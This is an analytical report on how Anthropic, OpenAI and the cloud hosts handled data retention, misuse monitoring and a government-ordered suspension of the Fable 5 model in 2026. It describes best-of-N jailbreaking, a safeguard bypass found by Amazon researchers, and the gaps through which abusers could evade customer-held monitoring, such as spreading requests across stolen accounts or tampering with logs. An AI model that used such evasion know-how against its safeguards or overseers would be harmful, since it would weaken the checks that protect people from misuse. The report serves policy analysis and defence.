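Anthropic classed both models as "Covered Models", which need protections that work on stored text as well as on single requests. In June, Anthropic's *Covered Models* stated that its policies for these models "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds, and that zero data retention was unavailable on any platform offering them. Automated systems would check the stored text, and Anthropic would delete it after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer. According to Constellation Research's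 *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the text and to log every time a person read it.

Users of Anthropic's own apps noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The data retention rule affected businesses that had arranged for their data not to be stored, many of them on cloud platforms.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that data is retained because some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be made up of steps that each look ordinary. The earlier example of 40 linked accounts shows the same problem.

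AWS keeps much less of the traffic to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, such as GPT-5.5. It stores only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing.

Retaining only flagged traffic would miss the successful attempts in Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many variations of a prompt. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others. After 300 variations, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average, the retained traffic would include 297 failed attempts but not the three that worked. An investigator would know that somebody had attacked the model but not what the attacker had learned. Retaining all traffic would show both, but it would also store the text of customers who had done nothing wrong.

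### Opting in on Bedrock

Bedrock refused requests to Fable unless the customer had turned on the "provider_data_share" setting, which let AWS store the customer's text and share it with Anthropic for possible human review. AWS warned at the end of its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary."

The customer could apply the setting to a whole account or a single project, and a project's setting took priority. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, opting in did not mean that AWS would share text sent to older models. AWS later recommended a separate project for Fable so that other work could stay under zero retention.

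Under the June rules, if Fable's classifiers declined a request and the customer sent it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, AWS neither stored the Opus answer nor shared it with Anthropic. Investigators would therefore not see the final answers to the requests that looked most suspicious.

The two companies also gave different accounts of where the text went. AWS said it left AWS, while Anthropic said on its help page that text retained from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out on 10 June that both could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the text where AWS stored it. He thought customers could not rely on that without a clear written answer.

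AWS later changed the arrangement. ConductAtlas recorded that on 2 September AWS removed from its service terms a reference to the agreement governing data transfers to Anthropic. The November version of AWS's *Data retention* describes a new setting, "aws_review", that lets AWS keep the text and have its own staff review it without sharing it with the developer. The old setting still works but now has the same effect. AWS says it does not share customers' content with developers "today", which leaves open whether it did so in June.

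| Models on Bedrock | Text stored | Who may review it | Does the developer receive the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models before Fable 5 | None | Nobody | No |
| Fable 5, rule of June 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Anthropic | Yes, according to AWS |
| Fable 5, rule of November 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if a classifier flags it | No |
| OpenAI's closed models, rule of November 2026 | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated checks only | No |

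Under the November rule, AWS can run an improved classifier on the past month's requests to Fable, which was impossible on Bedrock in 2024. But Anthropic again cannot compare Bedrock conversations with those on its own API.

### What customers objected to

Farris mainly objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the model companies. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, but with fewer features." Anthropic had also become a sub-processor, another company handling the customer's data. A regulated firm would have to amend its data agreements and check its legal basis for each use of the model, and its lawyers had no warning before the launch.

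He also raised the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. AWS is an American company too, so a European bank on Bedrock already faced this risk in principle. However, AWS had stored none of the bank's prompts, and the authorities would now be able to demand a copy kept for 30 days.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected similar reactions from Reddit. A German practitioner called the rule "a deal breaker". A healthcare customer asked how it could share patient data with Anthropic when its business associate agreement, the contract that American health privacy law requires, was with AWS. The later change to review by AWS should largely solve the healthcare customer's problem, but a hospital still has to accept that AWS keeps a copy of the data and that an AWS employee may read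 part of it.

Customers' security teams also had to control who could change the setting, which went live at the same time as the model. Anyone with a suitable key could change it for a whole account with a single command. AWS logged these changes under a different source from other Bedrock activity, so existing alarms could miss them. An organisation could create a rule to block the setting, but according to Farris, AWS had not yet published instructions for doing so when its launch post appeared.

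Microsoft sold Fable through Foundry but limited its own employees' use of the model, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* noted that Anthropic could keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them as violations. For a company with valuable source code, a mistaken flag could therefore matter more than the 30-day rule.

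According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic later acknowledged that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Anthropic began replacing the rule for eligible customers in the autumn.

### Fable's classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8

Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. In a detailed account that it published after the suspension, Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

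- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are part of a security professional's normal work but look the same when a criminal does them. Anthropic intends to block these too, until it can better restrict them to people it knows to be legitimate.
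- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, should pass, and any block is an error.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only something harmless. Fable had a larger margin than any earlier model, so it blocked ordinary requests from more programmers and security staff.

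When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. AWS said this covered harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health, and that customers would pay only Opus prices for them. Anthropic had launched Fable with another safeguard that worked without telling the user. Willison (2026) quoted the company's apology two days later, in which it called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that those requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

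The available evidence suggests that the classifiers were meant to be the same on every cloud but that the fallback differed. The minor comparison site AI API Radar reported in *Claude Fable 5* that automatic server-side fallback was available only on Anthropic's own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic also runs. On Bedrock, Google's cloud and Foundry, customers had to add software to resend refused requests to another model. AWS described the fallback as automatic, but its June documentation refers to a customer redeeming a "fallback credit" on Opus 4.8 after a refusal, which fits AI API Radar's account better. Customers without the added software would presumably have got a refusal where users of Anthropic's own service got an answer.

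This difference affects convenience more than safety, because Fable did not answer the request in either case. Microsoft offered optional guardrails of its own in Foundry, added to Anthropic's. But neither AWS nor Microsoft gave test results in its launch post, so customers could not tell whether the classifiers were equally strong on each platform.

### The order of 12 June

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says only that the government became aware of the researchers' report. InfoQ (2026) cited reporting that Amazon's security team had taken the finding to the White House.

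On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said that day that the problem was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

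The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Cloud providers could hardly have checked it any better. AWS knows which company owns an account but has no reason to know the nationality of that company's engineers, let alone of the people who use its chatbot.

Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the same day that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) also suspended Fable in its Copilot coding assistant that day. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere.

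A single order to Anthropic thus reached its own apps, three clouds and products built on top of them. It helped that Anthropic had kept control of the weights or had given them only to large companies that would cooperate. AWS also showed that it can withdraw a Claude model within a day of a request, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer says a contract must guarantee. But AWS had little reason to argue with a request backed by a government order. A withdrawal might take longer if Anthropic requested it on its own judgement and AWS's customers were complaining.

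For those customers, the effect was much broader than the text of the order, since even an American company with only American staff lost the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call Fable, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically, and to make sure no supplier was still sending requests to it. Customers who had opted in to data sharing during Fable's three days on Bedrock had to turn the setting off themselves to restore their previous protection.

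### The new classifier and the return

The government treated the suspension as temporary. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible". Relations had been tense, however. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

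Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

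On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, about 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

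| Platform | Withdrawn | Fable 5 returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps and API | 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12 June | 1 July, though some ways of calling it still failed |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Google's Agent Platform | 12 June | After 30 June; exact day unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | 12 June | Soon after 1 July; exact day unclear |

Fable 5 returned to Bedrock almost as soon as it returned to Anthropic's own service. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog announced that it would be back on Bedrock the next day. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer in Japan got a response from the model at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on 1 July, when it was still 30 June in California. The number of regions listing the model had grown from two to five. But the newer endpoint that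 AWS had recommended at launch returned an error saying the model did not exist, and a request from the Tokyo region failed because of the data retention setting.

traeai reproduces GitHub's announcement of 1 July that Copilot had Fable again. Google was slower, or at least less definite. A Google Cloud forum post about Claude Sonnet 5, which Google listed on 30 June, said that Fable would be "returning soon". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the launch on 9 June but not the return.

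Bedrock therefore had the new classifier within about a day of the controls being lifted, far faster than the slow cloud in the earlier hypothetical example. This is encouraging, but replacing a classifier on a busy service is harder. AWS was restoring a model that nobody was using, and it could prepare while it waited for the government.

### Whether the bypass justified the order

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin, where the work is routine defence.

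If that is right, the order had little effect on security. Foreign users cut off from Fable could still get the same results from Kimi, which the order did not cover because it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The new classifier may not have changed much for these tasks either, since it passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Users could still find the vulnerabilities unless Opus's own safeguards refuse the request.

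The government still had a reasonable concern. On 12 June, officials had a report that the safeguards could fail on a model whose unguarded version Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in that report, and a technique that gets past a classifier on easy tasks might also work on hard ones. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Testing the technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find would have been more informative, though Anthropic did say that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to such a model.

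Even if the concern was sound, a ban based on nationality did not address it well. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access under the order if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The government may have chosen export controls more because it could impose them within hours than because they suited the risk.

The case also shows that it is both useful and awkward for a cloud host to test a model it sells. Amazon has skilled security researchers, early experience with Mythos through Project Glasswing, and good reason to find flaws before attackers use them against its customers, but it also trains models that compete with Claude. Its researchers found a weakness that Anthropic had missed, and Herzog says that Amazon's AI Red Team then helped improve Fable's protections. But if a report to the government can take a model offline worldwide,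 developers may become more wary about which partners get early access and try harder to have findings reported to them first.

### A shared scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic drew the narrower lesson that governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

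The score comes from four measures. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Breadth is how many tasks the same technique works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Their scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the flaw will take a long time to fix or one output is dangerous enough by itself.

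A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious, but one that does so now scores zero because every scanner detects it. Anthropic says weaker models could match the Amazon bypass, the finding that led to Fable's worldwide shutdown. If so, the bypass would probably have rated CJS-0 or close to it.

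The rule makes sense for judging one jailbreak at a time. Over several years, though, each powerful model that a company releases raises the level of what is "already available", so the same behaviour in the next model counts as less serious. Companies could make dangerous capabilities common and then score them as harmless. The scale also leaves room for dispute about which tools count as widely available, and the developer of the flawed model has a reason to choose a comparison that makes the flaw look less serious.

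Herzog welcomed the scale on behalf of AWS, but it is a shared vocabulary that does not bind the government, which could still issue an order over a CJS-1 finding. Anthropic tried to reduce that risk by promising officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. It also set up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock and a public programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed their severity. A partner's servers would need those protections as quickly as Anthropic's own, but the draft has no separate measure of how long each cloud takes to install them.

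The US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government decisions about releases.

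## Customer-held logs and vetted access through clouds, August to December 2026

Fable 5 came back in July, but Anthropic's 30-day storage rule still made it hard for many banks, hospitals and law firms to use. OpenAI announced a way round this problem on 19 August, and Anthropic followed on 1 September. Both proposed to leave the stored text with the customer and have automated systems search it for patterns. A bank could then keep its promises to its clients, but the organisation whose account was under suspicion would hold the evidence of any misuse.

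### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) puts a customer's activity data in the customer's own cloud storage, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, under the customer's own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse "a rolling window of traffic" for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Any flag goes straight to the customer, whose own staff investigate it.

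Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, to which the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they spent months considering who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a human might look.

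Two customer complaints explain much of the result. A company that adds a data vendor has to notify its clients and update contracts, so many customers wanted the text to stay with the cloud provider they already used. Many also have to follow rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to do any human review.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options, so a firm could presumably store its own logs and still let Anthropic's staff read flagged text. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage, reads, writes and data transfers out of its systems.

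Anthropic's announcement did not explain where the analysis runs, but the egress fee is a small clue. A customer testimonial, evidently from Wells Fargo, describes the bank keeping custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The detection software might run inside the bank's cloud account, or it might copy the logs to Anthropic's servers, analyse them and discard them. Only the second would normally cause much egress. In either case the software has to read the text, so the customer must let it use the encryption keys. Withdrawing this permission would stop the monitoring, and Anthropic did not say how it would respond if a customer did so.

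Anthropic promised equivalent controls to customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and is working to support other companies' products built on Claude. On Bedrock, the controls must be consistent with AWS's November statement that it does not share customers' content with developers. They would be if Anthropic's detector runs inside AWS, or if AWS runs it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

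OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP) for API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI already screened these customers' requests one at a time, and PSP also lets its systems compare related requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest someone is preparing a cyberattack.

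The consultancy Convective described the mechanism in September, drawing on OpenAI's implementation guide. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, it works in four steps:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own S3 or Azure storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
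3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy. If the customer manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.
4. If the automated review finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, without any of the text.

OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets a fuller alert and can investigate in its own systems. The customer may choose to show OpenAI some of the text, for example to appeal a ban.

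PSP therefore stores an incomplete record. In the earlier example of an attacker who rewords a prompt 300 times, the classifier flagged 297 attempts and missed the three that worked. If the sampling policy picked 5% of unflagged requests, an invented figure, the chance of storing at least one of the three would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. OpenAI would probably learn of the attack from the flagged attempts, but neither company would likely have a PSP record of what the attacker obtained. Anthropic's "rolling window of traffic" sounds more complete, but Anthropic did not specify whether it includes every request.

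OpenAI's developer documentation says that it can also withdraw zero retention for a model from specific customers, after notifying them in writing. It then has two alternatives. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages, and no human reviews them unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity", it may keep whatever its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. Whichever rule applies, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

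Some parts of OpenAI's API are not eligible for zero retention. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, so it still has data it can inspect when a customer trains a model.

OpenAI's customers can also retrieve alerts about AI agents, for example when an agent may have moved or destroyed data without its user intending it. Each alert includes a request number and shows whether OpenAI registered a block, though OpenAI warns that a registered block does not confirm that the model stopped. The reason field is blank for zero-retention requests. A customer without its own logs could not match the request number to a request.

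The table compares the arrangements on the developers' own services.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who analyses it | Who gets the alert | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for Fable | Anthropic, 30 days | Anthropic's systems, with human review possible | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| EFS with all three options | Customer | Automated systems that Anthropic operates | Customer; Anthropic's share not published | Customer; Anthropic only if it learns of the problem |
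| Zero retention with PSP | Customer, flagged and sampled text, 30 days | OpenAI's automated systems | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Both |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, encrypted | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI, as a limited signal | OpenAI |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged text | OpenAI's classifiers and staff | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### How the two designs handle four kinds of abuse

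EFS is well suited to cases of stolen credentials. Anthropic lists stolen credentials among the things its systems look for, and the alert goes to the victim, who can cancel the key and knows which employees were supposed to be using it. A thief who writes nothing prohibited might still attract attention by working at odd hours or from an unusual location. PSP should catch a thief who uses the model for an attack, but OpenAI's announcement does not list signs of theft among the things PSP detects.

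An intruder may also have more than the model key. Somebody with as much access as the intruder Sysdig investigated might delete the logs or intercept the alerts. Customers could guard against this by keeping the logs in a separate account with different administrators.

Both designs could catch an employee who uses the company's Claude or GPT access to write malware. The employer can connect a flagged request to a person more easily than a developer can, and can also interview that person, check other systems and call the police. Both designs are weaker against an employee who administers the storage or works on the team that receives the alerts. Banks already plan for such insiders, but smaller companies often have one person who both administers the storage and handles the alerts.

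The published EFS design is weakest when the customer is itself the abuser. If a front company used Fable to plan break-ins, the flag would go to the front company, which would learn that it had been noticed and could change its methods. Anthropic would find out only if its own systems also kept a signal, and it has not published whether they do. Its phrase "no Anthropic human review required" leaves room for review in some circumstances. The bankers' question about when a human may look suggests that there are agreed conditions, but Anthropic has not published them.

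PSP handles this better because OpenAI gets its own alert and can act on it. But OpenAI would have to act without reading the conversation, and a category and severity aren't enough to tell a criminal from a security firm testing a client's network. The suspected customer decides what further evidence to share and could leave out the worst of it. OpenAI might be able to tell from its index that a record is missing, but not what it contained. OpenAI has to give notice before switching the customer to Safety Retention for a better view, so a careful abuser would behave until it could move elsewhere.

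The companies' main answer is that they choose who gets these arrangements. Anthropic says on its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that it will confirm each organisation's eligibility and that applying does not guarantee access. OpenAI also requires approval for zero retention and makes those customers responsible for their users' conduct. A regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers, and an unknown company with a new credit card would probably stay under the ordinary 30-day rule. The real-time classifiers also keep running, since Anthropic says none of the EFS options changes how the model behaves. These are good reasons to expect few abusers among the exempt customers, but they depend on the vetting, and a firm that passed it can change hands or start misusing its access.

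Suppose a group steals access keys from four companies and sends a quarter of its requests through each. Each company's text is now stored separately under its own encryption keys, so the monitoring resembles the four unconnected clouds in the earlier calculation, where each had a 75% chance of noticing its share. The four companies have no reason to know about each other, so someone who sees all four companies' alerts would have to connect them.

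Anthropic argues that detection needs data "correlated across time and accounts", but it does not specify whether that includes accounts belonging to different customers. Cognition, a software company it quotes as a customer, says that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". If that is true for all customers, Anthropic cannot match text or identities across them, though it might still compare anonymous traces, such as a hash of a distinctive piece of code. OpenAI would at least see four alerts of the same type in the same week, which would give it a reason to ask the four companies for more information. OpenAI lists bad actors who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks that PSP is meant to address, but a category and a severity would give it little basis for recognising that the same group was involved.

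### Checking what the monitoring software does

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks PSP is entirely feasible but hard to verify. A customer can confirm that encrypted files are in its storage, but it is much harder to confirm what another company's software does with the text after decrypting it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia also said that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something, and that the work of investigating had moved to the customer. By contrast, he said, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate cases itself. A week later Anthropic announced EFS, under which the customer holds the text and receives the alert.

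Cryptographic tools could help with verification. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a server's processor that the server's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets the server prove to an outsider which software it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

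Updates are one example of the problem. A new detector is new code that reads the customer's text, so a cautious bank would keep using the old one while it inspects the replacement. The time it takes to fix a flaw could then vary between firms as well as between clouds.

### The rollout and the rules in the meantime

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers. OpenAI began offering it to API customers in phases on 22 September, and by November had included it in its developer documentation, which also refers to a technical white paper. OpenAI describes PSP as a feature of its own API. Azure storage can hold the records, but that does not mean PSP covers OpenAI's models when Microsoft runs them, and OpenAI has promised no equivalent on Bedrock or Google's cloud.

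EFS is at an earlier stage. Anthropic planned to release it in phases and make it broadly available in the autumn. After Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic still wrote on its help page that it was "introducing" EFS. It promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS is ready.

This interim rule is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument for storing text. The company probably judged that established firms posed little risk for a few months, or that losing them would cost too much. While the exemption lasts, there may be no record for Anthropic or the customer to search.

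The promise did not mention Fable 5.2, which came later. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists it with its predecessors and the Mythos models as requiring 30 days of storage, unless the company expressly authorises an exception. A customer that upgrades may therefore have to ask again.

By December, monitoring still differed considerably between platforms, even for the same model.

| Model and platform | Text stored | Who can search it for patterns | What the developer receives |
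|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Anthropic's API | All, 30 days, unless Anthropic grants an exception | Anthropic | The text |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All, up to 30 days | AWS | No text |
| OpenAI's models on its own API | By default, abuse logs for up to 30 days; with PSP, flagged and sampled text in the customer's storage | OpenAI | The text, or a category and severity under PSP |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged text, up to 30 days; nothing for exempt customers | AWS, automatically | No text |

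In 2024, a customer that wanted nobody to keep its text would choose Bedrock. By late 2026 this had partly reversed. An eligible bank could use Fable 5.1 directly from Anthropic with no storage, while AWS's November rule called for up to 30 days of storage on Bedrock. AWS may have made an exception for the same customers, but its published rule did not mention one.

If EFS works the same way everywhere, as Anthropic intends, it would remove much of this difference for Claude. All three clouds would run the same monitoring, with the logs in the customer's account. For OpenAI's models, each host still writes its own rules.

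### Vetted access through a cloud

Developers offer their least restricted models through vetted access, in which they approve each customer and then relax some of the safeguards. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models, including through clouds, and customers who want a limited-availability model must ask their Anthropic account team.

OpenAI brought Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue to Bedrock in August. The names presumably come from "red team" and "blue team", the security industry's terms for attackers and defenders. OpenAI decides whether a customer qualifies, and AWS then grants access.

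Here OpenAI and AWS split a job that one company does on its own API. OpenAI has the application, which explains why the customer wanted the model, while AWS runs the service and sees how the customer uses it. If AWS's November rules for OpenAI's closed models also apply to Daybreak, OpenAI approves customers but cannot monitor how they use the model. AWS might see a security firm send thousands of requests about a hospital's network without knowing that the firm had told OpenAI it would test only its own software.

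Either company can probably end the arrangement. OpenAI can withdraw its approval, but AWS has to switch off the access, as it did for Fable in June. AWS can also suspend a customer that breaks AWS's terms. It is harder to notice that a customer should lose access, because OpenAI finds out only if AWS passes on what it sees or someone else reports the problem. A contract could require AWS to tell OpenAI the category of any serious flag, much as PSP does, without handing over the text.

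The record for Mythos on Bedrock is better if AWS applies its Fable rule, but EFS could change that. The financial technology company FIS, which tests Anthropic's models on its own systems through Project Glasswing, says that under EFS the retained data will stay in its own account and flags will go to its security team. This arrangement is sensible for a firm looking for flaws in its own software. But monitoring matters more when a customer has fewer safeguards, and under EFS the approved customer would do much of the monitoring itself.

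### The November pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In practice, the pause should also cover the clouds, because they can sell only the Claude models that Anthropic supplies. It does not remove models already on sale, so Fable 5.2 remains available to all commercial customers.

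During a pause on general release, Anthropic could still give a new model to approved partners, on its own service or through a cloud. The longer the pause lasts, the more of the use of its strongest models would go through vetted access. When the pause ends, if Anthropic judges the improved filters only by how they perform on its own servers, customers of a cloud that installs them late could get the new model with the old protection.
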